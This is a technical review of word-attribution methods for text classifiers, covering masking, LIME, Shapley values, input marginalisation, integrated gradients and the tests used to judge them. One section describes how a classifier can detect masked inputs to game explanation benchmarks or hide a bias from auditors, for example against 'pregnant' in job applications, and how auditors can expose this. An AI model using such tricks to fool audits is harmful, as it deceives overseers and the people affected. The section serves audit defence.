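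An unusual vector does not prove the output is wrong. Rychener and colleagues also tested whether masking whole sentences finds the important sentence in a passage more often than LIME does. With ten samples, their method scored 89 out of 100 and LIME scored 38. With a hundred samples, LIME reached 58. But hiding whole sentences, as in Zafar and colleagues' experiments, leaves far fewer possible masks, so sampling noise alone could explain much of the gap.

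### Which kinds of damage change a ranking

Removing words can lower the tracked output by more than the missing words contributed. If this extra drop depends only on how many words are missing, the ranking stays the same, because hiding one more word adds the same average drop whichever word it is. Every random-mask score therefore rises by the same constant. For example, if each hidden word lowers the output by an extra 0.02, a neutral word scores 0.02 instead of 0. This shift matters to anyone who reads the signs of the scores or ranks words by absolute size.

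The ranking of words changes if the damage to the sentence depends on which word is missing. Removing a verb may break a sentence that removing an adjective would leave intact, and the verb then scores higher because the sentence needs it grammatically. Averaging over more masks does not correct this, because the same damage recurs in every run.

Hase and colleagues question the usual form of the objection. They argue that, for one trained model, the output clearly changed because someone replaced the words. They object instead that the explanation depends on things readers don't expect. They imagine a BERT model that learns to classify the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, the user replaces the word with the mask token and compares the outputs. The training data never included a lone mask token with a label, so the model's output for it comes from the starting weights and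 training settings, not from anything the model learned about sentiment from the data. A different random seed could give the same word a different score.

### Filling the gaps with a language model

Kim and colleagues propose to replace the missing word with words that could plausibly stand there. Their method, input marginalisation, scores word i as

log-odds(f(text)) − log-odds(Σ P(w | other words) × f(text with w in place of word i))

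where f is the probability of the tracked class, the logarithms have base 2, and the sum runs over BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. BERT supplies the likelihood P of each candidate w. In the sentence about great fun, the word "not" would cut the probability to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a likelihood of only 0.002 in that position, so it hardly affects the average.

Kim and colleagues keep only candidates with a likelihood above 0.00001, because running the classifier on all of them would be too slow. Their results favoured marginalisation, which gave neutral words in film reviews an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 for the padding token. This fits the idea that unnatural gaps raise the scores of unimportant words. Harbecke and Alt proposed a similar replacement method in the same year.

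The formula extends to several gaps, but each added gap multiplies the number of forward passes. With ten candidates for each of ten gaps, a single masked text would need ten billion passes. BERT's predictions also get worse as more of the context is hidden, because its training hides only a small part of each text. For this reason, Kim and colleagues stop their evaluation once a fifth of the tokens have been replaced.

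Sampling and Occlusion, which Jin, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, introduced, uses a language model differently. It leaves the word or phrase of interest in place and resamples its neighbours:

score of phrase = average over K sampled contexts of [f(context with phrase) − f(context with padding instead)]

Jin and colleagues resample ten words around a phrase to draw 20 contexts, and replace only the phrase itself with padding. Like a random-mask score, the result is an average effect over many contexts, but those contexts contain plausible words instead of gaps.

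For BERT on film reviews, word scores from Sampling and Occlusion had a correlation of 0.63 with the coefficients of a linear classifier that ignores word order, compared with 0.22 for ordinary occlusion. This comparison somewhat favours Sampling and Occlusion, because the linear coefficients describe a word's general effect and resampling averages out the effect of the particular sentence. Sampling and Occlusion also raised agreement with people's sentiment ratings of whole phrases from 0.41 to 0.66. In a further test, resampling the neighbouring words gave better results than replacing them with padding.

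### The tests that judge a score

Nobody knows the true importance of each word in a real classifier, so researchers rely on indirect tests.

| Test | Procedure | Sign of a good score |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion curve | Remove words one at a time, highest score first, and plot the output | Small area under the curve |
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the top words and subtract the new output from the original one | Large difference |
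| Sufficiency | Keep only the top words and subtract the new output from the original one | Small difference |
| Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) | Remove the top words from every text and train a new classifier on what is left | Low accuracy |
| Human highlights | Compare the top words with those that people marked as important | Large overlap |
| Randomised weights | Replace part of the classifier's weights with random numbers and score the words again | Large change in the scores |

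The invented classifier for "witty tender gripping film" gives the full text 0.96, two words of praise 0.94 and one word 0.90. If an explanation picks only "witty", its comprehensiveness is 0.96 − 0.94 = 0.02 and its sufficiency is 0.96 − 0.90 = 0.06. The score stays high both when "witty" is the only word of praise kept and when it is the only one removed. Hase and colleagues average sufficiency over explanations that keep 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the tokens, so that the result depends less on one cut-off.

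Comparing an explanation with the words people highlight measures whether it looks plausible, not whether it is faithful to the classifier. If a classifier relies on "Posting" to recognise atheists, a faithful explanation should disagree with people's highlights. The test with randomised weights catches only scores that ignore the classifier, so a method can pass it and still rank the words badly.

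Deletion curves, comprehensiveness and sufficiency all remove words, so they have the same problem they are meant to check. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) show that these metrics also give better scores to whichever method removes words in the same way as the test. They scored the words of film reviews (SST-2) and sentence pairs (e-SNLI) with input marginalisation and three versions of leave-one-out. They drew deletion curves twice, once by cutting words out and once by replacing them with BERT's top prediction. The table gives the area under the curve, where lower is better.

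| Texts and test | Marginalisation | Padding token | Unknown-word token | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, test deletes words | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | **0.424** |
| Reviews, test uses BERT's words | **0.492** | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| Sentence pairs, test deletes words | 0.391 | 0.280 | 0.374 | **0.251** |
| Sentence pairs, test uses BERT's words | **0.282** | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 |

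Marginalisation ranks last whenever the test deletes words and first whenever BERT fills the gaps. Kim and colleagues reported only the test with BERT and did not include plain deletion among the methods they compared.

Leave-one-out gives its top score to the word whose deletion lowers the output most. The first step of the deletion curve deletes that word, so no other ranking can lower the output more at that step. Random-mask scores match the test less closely because they average over many contexts, but they still benefit if the test uses the same placeholder that was used to compute them.

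*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) advises researchers to compare methods under identical perturbations, since deletion results depend on how the test removes words. This makes the numbers comparable, but the comparison can still be unfair because any given perturbation suits some methods better than others. Repeating the test with two or three ways of removing words would show whether the winner changes.

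### Marginalisation against plain deletion

Pham and colleagues then compared input marginalisation with leave-one-out by deletion on four tests that don't have this bias. All their classifiers were BERT models. The texts were film reviews of about 20 tokens, sentence pairs of about 24, and passages with a question and a proposed answer (MultiRC) of about 299. Including the two deletion curves, they used six measures across three datasets, though they didn't apply every measure to every dataset. They found no evidence that marginalisation was better.

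The two methods performed almost equally well on the retraining tests. The table shows the accuracy of new classifiers on film reviews after the top 10, 20 or 30% of the words were deleted or replaced with BERT's suggestions. Lower accuracy is better, and accuracy on the full texts is 92.6%.

| Words chosen by | Deleted: 10% | 20% | 30% | Replaced: 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, deletion | 74.6 | 68.9 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 72.0 | 67.6 |
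| Marginalisation | 76.2 | 70.1 | 66.5 | 77.4 | 71.6 | 67.7 |
| LIME | 75.5 | 75.3 | 77.5 | 78.1 | 73.4 | 70.6 |
| LIME with BERT's words | 74.0 | 72.2 | 70.8 | 74.1 | 70.4 | 70.5 |
| Chance | 89.2 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 89.4 | 88.2 | 85.2 |

The only statistically significant difference between the first two rows is at 10% with deletion, in favour of leave-one-out.

Leave-one-out also agreed better with human highlights than marginalisation did. On film reviews, the overlap (words marked by both the method and the annotators, divided by words marked by either) was 0.28 for leave-one-out and 0.24 for marginalisation. On sentence pairs, counting only the words that all three annotators had marked, it was 0.34 and 0.28. Both methods did badly on the long passages, at 0.09 and 0.04.

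The test with randomised weights points to the cause. After Pham and colleagues randomised the last layer of the review classifier, 71% of the leave-one-out scores changed sign, compared with 62% of the marginalisation scores. Some marginalisation scores barely changed. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", the scores for "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero through three randomisations, although people consider these words important to the label.

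These words score near zero because BERT can guess them. On the probability scale, the original word's own term drops out of the difference, which leaves

f(text) − Σ P(w) × f(text with w) = Σ over other words w of P(w) × [f(text) − f(text with w)]

No bracket can exceed 1, so the difference can't exceed 1 minus the likelihood of the original word. BERT gives "hot" a likelihood of 0.9997, so the difference is at most 0.0003 for any classifier. Predictable words like this are common. With one word missing, BERT's top suggestion was the original word for 49% of tokens in the reviews, 59% in the sentence pairs and 65% in the long passages, with an average likelihood of 0.81 to 0.86.

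Pham and colleagues call this a theoretical flaw. It is a flaw if the goal is to find which words the classifier uses. Marginalisation measures what a word adds to the information in the rest of the sentence, and "hot" adds almost nothing before "air balloons". Both are reasonable things to measure, but people who use word scores usually want to know which words the classifier uses.

### Why filling gaps helped LIME

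LIME hides about half the words on average, so its samples are much more damaged than a text with one word missing. Pham and colleagues made a version that puts BERT's top suggestion in every gap, with 1,000 samples per text. In the table above, it does better than ordinary LIME in all six retraining columns, though the difference in the last one is negligible. Its overlap with human highlights was no better, at 0.317 compared with 0.319 for ordinary LIME, and training BERT further on film reviews did not help.

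The number of missing words explains most of the difference from leave-one-out. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the classifiers lost.

| Change to the text | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Long passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One token replaced by BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| About half the tokens deleted (LIME) | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

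Deleting one token does so little damage that BERT has almost nothing to repair, but the penalty on predictable words remains. Deleting half the tokens does a lot of damage, so repairs help more, and the penalty is probably smaller because BERT has less context from which to recover the original words. The last row reflects missing evidence as well as damage, since a reader who saw only half of each review would also make more mistakes.

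Filling the gaps with BERT still distorts a word's score when BERT restores the hidden word, because the average for "hidden" then includes texts that contain it. If BERT restores the word in a share r of the masks that hide it, the score shrinks to 1 − r times its proper size. For example, if BERT restores a word 65% of the time, its score drops from 0.20 to 0.07, below that of an unpredictable word that scores 0.10.

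Random masking at p = 0.5 hides about as many words as LIME, so the result for LIME is the more relevant one. It gives only weak support for filling gaps, because LIME with gaps filled by BERT beat simple leave-one-out in only three of the six columns. The retraining test also has its own biases. With ordinary LIME, accuracy after deletion rises from 75.3% to 77.5% as the share of deleted words grows from 20% to 30%, which lost evidence cannot explain. The remaining words probably reveal the label, since the rule for choosing which words to remove depends on the class.

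### Masking in current models

Most language models now predict the next token and have never learned a placeholder for missing words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that these models never learned to treat padding or zero vectors as an absence of information. The paper's own model is a diffusion model, which learns by restoring masked tokens at every position, so its mask token does represent missing information. BERT classifiers are an intermediate case because BERT's original training included the mask token, but its later training as a classifier usually does not. Kim and colleagues left the mask token out of their comparison for that reason.

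Blocking attention to a token hides it without a placeholder. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* uses this method to test importance scores, hiding tokens in order from most to least influential and also in the reverse order. If Pham and colleagues' finding carries over, scores will do better on this test when they also come from blocking attention.

When a prompt contains numbers, masking a single token can change a value instead of removing it. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains language models that classify table rows written as text, gives the example of "Age: 50", where masking the token "5" leaves "Age: 0". The method therefore masks each feature as a whole.

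Another approach keeps the placeholder and corrects the outputs. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study medical classifiers, including Llama-3.1-8B answering multiple-choice questions with some words replaced by the string "UNKWORDS". They measure how far masking shifts the predictions towards particular classes:

missingness bias = Σ over classes of m × log(m / c)

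Here m is the share of masked texts that the model puts in a class, and c is the same share for complete texts. The bias is zero if masking leaves the shares unchanged.

This measure can be large at high masking rates even when the model behaves correctly. If 60% of texts belong to one class and a mask hides every word, the best guess is always that class. Its share of predictions then rises from 60% to 100%, which gives a bias of 0.51.

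The correction, MCal, multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds a constant to each. Sridhar and colleagues fit the matrix and constants so that the corrected output on a masked text matches the model's prediction for the complete text. They recommend a separate correction for each share of missing words, because a single correction usually did worse than retraining the model. With separate corrections, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did. Replacing the placeholder with something else, which for text meant deleting the words, gave inconsistent results.

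Sridhar and colleagues tested the correction on LIME and SHAP explanations for brain scans, and sufficiency improved. For text, they offer selected examples with GPT-4o-mini. In one question about a drug's side effects, the correction raised LIME's score for "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a hallmark of the right answer, and lowered the score for "suprapubic", which only gives a location. The new scores look more sensible to a doctor, but they acknowledge that this still needs expert validation and tests of faithfulness. The correction also requires logits, which some paid interfaces do not provide.

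Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, correct the model's confidence instead. Their method divides the logits by a number called the temperature, which differs for each range of masking rates. With two classes, using one temperature for all masks would divide every log-odds score by the same number and leave the ranking unchanged, so only differences between temperatures can reorder words. They report more robust explanations for images and tables, but not for text.

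They also prove an upper bound on how far poor calibration can distort a single explanation. At 95% confidence, this bound on the average squared error is at least 4.9. Scores based on probabilities lie between −1 and 1, so the squared error cannot exceed 4 anyway, and the theorem adds no guarantee in practice.

### Classifiers that agree on every real text

Training data constrains a classifier's output on real texts but hardly constrains it on texts full of gaps. Two classifiers can therefore give the same output for every text anyone would write but different outputs once words are masked. Since random-mask scores come almost entirely from masked texts, a word's score can also differ between the two classifiers.

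Lin and colleagues make this precise. Suppose two models differ by at most ε on real texts, and let Q be the probability that a masked text, once the gaps have been filled in some way, is a real text. For outputs between 0 and 1, their argument gives

difference between the two masked outputs ≤ Q × ε + (1 − Q)

When a placeholder replaces the removed words, Q is close to 0 and the limit is close to 1, so the two models' random-mask scores can differ by any amount. If the replacements instead follow the exact distribution of real text given the remaining words, Q is 1 and the limit is ε, so the scores can differ by at most 2ε.

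Jin and colleagues trained one network on film reviews and a second on the same reviews plus isolated words with the wrong labels. The second network learned to give single words the opposite label, but it was just as accurate on reviews. When they scored each word by feeding it to the network by itself, the scores' correlation with the linear classifier's coefficients fell from 0.68 for the first network to −0.38 for the second. The correlation for Sampling and Occlusion, which keeps most of the sentence filled in, stayed above 0.60. Random-mask scores at a very low keep probability also depend on nearly isolated words, so they would be misleading for the second network too.

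The tests are just as easy to manipulate. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) put a detector in front of a BERT classifier. The classifier answers as usual when the detector recognises a complete text, but the system reports zero confidence in the original class when the detector recognises a text without its top words. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the accuracy of the predictions. The score for randomly highlighted words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME achieved without the detector.

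Someone could use the same trick to hide a classifier's bias from an audit. Imagine a classifier that screens application letters and gives any letter containing "pregnant" a 0.1 chance of acceptance. But when it detects a placeholder, it ignores "pregnant" and returns 0.8 if "experienced" is present and 0.3 if not. For a 20-word letter containing both words, masking at p = 0.5 keeps the full text about once in a million draws. "Pregnant" therefore gets a random-mask score of 0 and "experienced" gets 0.5, so the classifier looks fair.

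Leave-one-out would expose this fraud because it uses the full text. Every word except "experienced" would score 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7, including "a" and "the", which makes no sense for an honest classifier. A better-disguised fraud would switch only when many words are missing. Leave-one-out would then give "pregnant" a strongly negative score, contradicting the random-mask score of 0. Auditors can also write natural variants of the letter, with and without the suspicious word, and compare the outputs directly. Deleting words instead of replacing them with a placeholder gives little protection, since Rychener and colleagues' detector could recognise texts with only five words missing.

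Filling gaps with realistic text is a better defence. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' use of sensitive features was hidden from LIME and SHAP but revealed by realistic fillings. However, realistic fillings cannot always show which word a classifier uses. Suppose one classifier uses only "hot" and another only "air", and the two words always occur together. The classifiers agree on every real text, so realistic fillings must give them the same scores. A placeholder can tell them apart, but only by using unrealistic texts, on which a classifier can behave differently than it does on real ones.

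Differences like these can arise without bad intent. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* compares language models' outputs on masked multiple-choice questions before and after trivial changes to the prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers". Even when the answer stayed the same, 60 to 80% of the important word effects and interactions reversed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. An auditor who masks a sensitive word and finds no effect has learned how the model treats texts with gaps. The auditor still needs to test complete texts to check that the model treats real ones the same way.

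## How gradient scores differ in what they compute

The simplest gradient scores run the model only on the complete text, so they avoid texts with gaps. They measure how fast the output changes as the numbers that represent a word inside the model change. One backward pass, which works through the network from output to input, gives these derivatives for every word at once. Training uses the same calculation, which requires the model's weights.

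### Turning a list of derivatives into one score

A word's embedding x has many entries, 768 in the standard version of BERT, so its gradient g is a list of 768 derivatives. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, compare the usual ways of reducing this list to one number per word:

- The **gradient mean** averages the entries of g.
- The **L1 norm** adds up their absolute values, and the **L2 norm** is the square root of the sum of their squares.
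- **Gradient × input** multiplies each entry of g by the matching entry of x and adds up the products, which gives the dot product g · x.

These can put the same two words in opposite orders. The next table uses invented embeddings with only two entries.

| Word | Gradient | Embedding | Mean | L1 norm | L2 norm | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | (3, −4) | (1, 1) | −0.5 | 7 | 5 | −1 |
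| tender | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 3 |

The L2 norm of the gradient is the rate at which the output rises when the embedding moves in the most effective direction. "Slow" has steep derivatives, so both norms rank it first. Gradient × input measures change only along the line from zero to the word's embedding, where the two derivatives of "slow" nearly cancel. The mean uses the direction in which every embedding entry increases equally, which has no particular connection to the word.

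Bastings and colleagues show that in a film review classified by BERT, the token "eastwood" had the highest score by the L2 norm and the lowest by gradient × input. Norms also lose the sign. In an example from Lopardo and colleagues, every gradient score highlighted the word "questionable", but gradient × input was the only one of them to show that it counted against the positive class.

Gradient × input can be read as an estimate of the effect of removing a token. If the output were a linear function of the token's embedding x, with gradient g, shrinking x to zero would lower the output by exactly g · x. Replacing zero with the mask token's embedding m gives g · (x − m), which estimates the token's leave-one-out score. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) used this estimate to choose which amino acids in a protein to change.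 It performed about as well as masking the amino acids one at a time.

Lopardo and colleagues derive formulas for the gradient and for LIME's coefficient in a network with one attention layer. The gradient depends on what the word contributes to the output and on how changing its embedding would shift attention towards or away from it. LIME's coefficient also depends on the word's contribution, but subtracts what the placeholder would contribute in the same position. A word that contributes about as much as the placeholder therefore gets a LIME score near zero, even if its gradient is large.

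### Integrated gradients

A derivative measures only how the output responds to very small changes in the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that equals x up to x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 its derivative is 0, although the output is 1 there and 0 at x = 0.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages derivatives along a path. The path starts at a baseline b, a set of embeddings that represents missing words, and moves all the embeddings in a straight line to those of the real text:

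integrated gradient of word i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · average of gᵢ over the points b + α(x − b), for α from 0 to 1

The scores add up to f(text) − f(baseline), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness and that corresponds to the efficiency property of Shapley values. Software approximates the average gradient with a limited number of steps, and Sarpong and Commey point out that gradient × input is this approximation with one step and a baseline of zero.

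### When the output has levelled off

Suppose a classifier's logit for the positive class is three times the number of visible praise words, and its other logit is always 0. The text has three praise words. Each one's embedding is a single number, 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is hidden. With all three present, the positive logit is 9 and the positive class has probability 0.9999.

| Score of each praise word | Tracking the probability | Tracking the logit |
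|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.0004 | 3 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.002 | 3 |
| Random masking, p = 0.5 | 0.136 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.167 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 0.167 | 3 |

The gradient of the probability is 3 × P × (1 − P), which is close to zero because 1 − P is only 0.00012. The output has saturated, or levelled off, so small changes to the text barely affect it. Leave-one-out does little better, because the two remaining words keep the probability at 0.998. In random masking, a quarter of the contexts contain neither of the other two words, and adding the word to those contexts raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.95.

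Gradient × input gives a score of 0.0004 for the probability and 3 for the logit, while all five methods give 3 for the logit. The choice of output can therefore matter more than the choice of method, so *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) requires every method in a comparison to explain the same output.

Tracking the logit removes only the saturation at the end of the network. Suppose the network squashes the evidence earlier, so that the logit is 4 times the probability from the example, plus 0.1 if the word "film" is present. Even on the logit scale, each praise word gets 0.0015 from gradient × input and 0.009 from leave-one-out, so both methods rank "film" first with 0.1. Each praise word gets 0.54 from random masking and 0.67 from integrated gradients.

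*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) shows this kind of saturation in recurrent networks (which read a text one token at a time) whose inner workings are known. When saturation was strongest, gradient × input gave every token a score of zero, while integrated gradients performed much better.

Integrated gradients only partly avoids the effects of saturation. In the example with three praise words, the second half of the path accounts for only 2% of each score because the probability has nearly levelled off by then, but real networks can behave differently. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) divided the paths of an image classifier into an unsaturated and a saturated part. The complete scores were more similar to the scores from the saturated part, which looked noisier. This is consistent with completeness, because large positive and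 negative scores can cancel while the output hardly changes.

### Logit, probability or log-odds

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out how softmax transforms a gradient. For class c,

gradient of P_c = P_c × (gradient of z_c − Σ P_j × gradient of z_j)

where the sum runs over all classes j. The expression in brackets is the gradient of log P_c. A little algebra shows that the gradient of P_c is also P_c × (1 − P_c) times the gradient of the log-odds. These factors are the same for every word, so for one gradient at the full text, the probability, its logarithm and the log-odds all give the same ranking. Saturation at the softmax makes all the scores small without reordering them.

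The raw logit can rank words differently. If a word adds 2 to the logit of every class, its logit score is 2, but it has no effect on any probability. Lerma and Lucas add that two trained networks can give identical probabilities around an input and still have very different logit gradients. They generally prefer probabilities, but suggest logits for methods whose gradients vanish near saturation. The log-odds avoid both problems, for masking as well as for gradients, because they depend only on the probabilities and do not flatten as P approaches 1.

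*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) measured how much the ranking of prompt tokens changes with the choice of logit, log-probability or probability. Spearman's correlation was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. The last figure is surprising because the two gradients differ only by a constant factor. The low correlation presumably comes from combining gradients at several inputs, or from numerical error.

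With integrated gradients, the factor P × (1 − P) changes along the path, so using the probability instead of the logit can change the ranking. Bastings and colleagues trained BERT on film reviews containing an inserted token that decided the label, and checked how often each method ranked that token first. With the mask token as the baseline, integrated gradients ranked it first in 71% of short reviews when applied to the logit and 48% when applied to the probability. Plain gradient scores did almost equally well with either. For image classifiers, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the gap between logit and probability scores narrows as the number of classes grows.

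### A gradient over whole words

As shown earlier, the random-mask score is also a gradient, with respect to the word's keep probability. The expected output F is linear in that probability. But the output f is usually curved in the embedding, so its slope at the full text may not predict how removing the word changes the output.

The Shapley value is the average of the random-mask scores over all keep probabilities, so it is integrated gradients applied to F instead of f, with the empty text as the baseline. The next table again shows the probability, this time along both paths for a praise word from the saturation example.

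| Share of the path | Gradient × input at that point | Random-mask score at that p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.453 |
| 0.25 | 0.259 | 0.272 |
| 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.136 |
| 0.75 | 0.004 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| Average over the whole path | 0.167 | 0.167 |

In the middle column, the gradient at each point is multiplied by the word's full embedding. Halfway along the path, integrated gradients uses a text in which every praise word has half its normal strength, and the probability is 0.989. Random masking either keeps each praise word at full strength or removes it. With half of them removed on average, the mean probability is 0.919. The final averages agree because the three praise words are interchangeable and both methods divide the same total.

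Integrated gradients and the Shapley value generally give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of its two inputs. The inputs are 1 and 3, and both have a baseline of 0. The first input is always the smaller one on the straight path from the baseline, so integrated gradients gives it the whole output of 1 and gives the second input 0. Hiding either input reduces the output to 0, so the Shapley value gives each of them 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

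*Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Parilina and Zhao, 2026) estimates the derivatives of F at 11 or 21 evenly spaced keep probabilities and combines them by Simpson's rule, a standard formula for the area under a curve. With three interchangeable words, three points are enough to get the Shapley value exactly. Weighting the random-mask scores at p = 0, 0.5 and 1 in the ratio 1:4:1 gives (0.453 + 4 × 0.136 + 0.002) / 6 = 0.167. The paper's full method also samples very small and very large contexts more heavily, so it converges to a somewhat different average.

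### Baselines and embeddings that match no word

Gradient scores also have an out-of-distribution problem. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) points out that a tiny change to an embedding produces a vector that belongs to no token, so it can't occur in real text. Integrated gradients runs the model on a series of such vectors along a path. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) bends the path so that its points lie close to the embeddings of real words.

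Sundararajan and colleagues recommend zero vectors as the baseline for text, because training tends to leave unimportant words with short embeddings. They acknowledge that a text of zero vectors is not a valid input. Other common baselines fill the text with the mask token, the padding token, the unknown-word token or the average embedding. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) leaves the start and end tokens unchanged in its baseline, so those tokens score zero.

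Sundararajan and colleagues also advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero, because otherwise the scores explain the difference from a baseline that already favours some class. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compared baselines made of mask tokens and padding tokens. For texts of 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 with mask tokens and 1.12 with padding tokens. For a single token, the outputs were 1.36 and 1.40, so neither baseline was neutral.

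The choice of baseline can decide whether integrated gradients works. Bastings and colleagues tested the method with the logit as the output. On long film reviews, it ranked the inserted token first in 99% of reviews with the mask baseline, 59% with zero vectors and 28% with padding. On short reviews, padding did best, with 79%.

Their BERT results for zero vectors match those for gradient × input to two decimals in all nine settings, whichever output they tracked. This is probably because BERT rescales each token's vector to a standard size before its first attention layer. Shrinking the vectors therefore leaves the output unchanged until they are almost zero, and the gradient at each step of the path is the gradient at the full text multiplied by a constant. If they took gradients with respect to the vectors just before the rescaling, gradient × input should be close to zero, and both rankings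 consist mostly of numerical error. Checking whether the scores add up to f(text) − f(baseline), as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, would reveal the problem.

Sequential integrated gradients, a variant that the 2025 study of sociopsychological markers also describes, is in effect a masking method. Each word's baseline is the text with only that word replaced by the mask token. The text and baseline differ only in that word, so by completeness its score is f(text) − f(text with the word masked). This is the leave-one-out score, which takes less computation to calculate directly.

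### Cost and access

A backward pass that computes only the input derivatives takes about as much computation as a forward pass. The table counts both kinds of pass for a 50-word text.

| Score | Approximate passes | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, gradient × input | 2 | Weights |
| Leave-one-out | 51 | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients, 20 to 300 steps | 40 to 600 | Weights |
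| Random masking, 1,000 masks | 1,001 | Outputs |

The range for integrated gradients comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, who found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the correct total. They needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model, which makes the method take as much computation as random masking. The placement of the steps also affects the scores. In the saturation example, taking ten gradients at the ends of ten equal steps gives each praise word 0.129, while taking them at the midpoints gives the correct 0.167.

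When there are many texts to explain, the main reason to use a single gradient is that it takes little compute. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their attribution scores on multiple-choice questions, uses gradient × input partly because it needs only one forward and one backward pass per sample. Gradient scores also have no sampling noise, so users don't need to work out how many masks would give a stable ranking.

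Users of a model behind a paid interface usually have no access to its gradients, however, which leaves them with the masking methods.

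## Experiments comparing masking with gradients

Anyone with access to a model's weights can compute both masking and gradient scores, so the choice depends on how often the two disagree and which is more faithful when they do. The experiments in this section all use leave-one-out, LIME or various estimates of Shapley values rather than the plain random-mask score. Leave-one-out results carry over to random masks only when the keep probability p is close to 1. LIME and Shapley sampling hide many words at once, so their results are a better guide to random masking at p = 0.5.

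### Agreement between the scores

Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, replace words with likely alternatives instead of hiding them. Their method, OLM, resembles input marginalisation but uses probabilities instead of log-odds. For each position, they draw 100 words from BERT's predictions and run the classifier on the text with each one substituted. The original word's score is the probability of the correct class for the original text minus the average probability over the 100 versions.

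They explained the predictions of RoBERTa models on three tasks: natural language inference (MNLI), sentiment classification of film reviews (SST-2), and judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). For each sentence, they correlated OLM's scores with those of five other methods, then averaged the correlations over the dataset.

| Method compared with OLM | MNLI | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
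| Leave-one-out, deletion | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Leave-one-out, unknown-word token | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Absolute gradient | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Gradient × input | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

On every task, OLM agreed most with leave-one-out, but only moderately. In the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", only OLM gave "forced" a high score. BERT's replacements included "warm" and "beautiful", either of which made the classifier call the review positive. Leave-one-out deletes "forced" without putting anything in its place, so it doesn't compare the word with alternatives as OLM does. The two methods differ most on CoLA, probably because deleting a word can make a sentence ungrammatical, which is what that classifier is trained to detect.

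The table doesn't show how well deletion agrees with gradients. On MNLI, the correlation with OLM is 0.60 for deletion and −0.03 for gradient × input, so the correlation between deletion and gradient × input could be anywhere from −0.82 to 0.78. The near-zero gradient × input row may also be mostly numerical error, because RoBERTa rescales its token vectors as BERT does. In the review above, the largest gradient × input score was 0.00011.

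Two studies from 2026 directly compare integrated gradients with a masking method, Partition SHAP. Partition SHAP arranges the tokens of a text in a tree of neighbouring groups, masks whole groups, and divides each group's score among its members. The resulting scores approximate Owen values, a version of Shapley values for players who belong to groups.

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, studied a BERT model that detects dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. The model fills in a missing word after "Patient has diagnosis", and label words such as "healthy" and "dementia" decide the class. On the 48 test transcripts, the masking and gradient methods both mainly highlighted vocabulary from the picture, such as "reach" and "cookies", and conversational words such as "well".

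Integrated gradients and Partition SHAP agreed much less on single words. Of the 20 words with the most extreme average scores from integrated gradients, only 11 had the same sign under Partition SHAP. If the signs were random, at least 11 would match 41% of the time. The rank correlation was 0.36, below the threshold of about 0.45 for significance at the 5% level with 20 words.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from differences between the trained models rather than between the methods. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde averaged integrated gradients over five training runs but ran Partition SHAP on only one. Across the five runs, the integrated gradients score of "cookies" averaged 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so its sign can change when the model is retrained.

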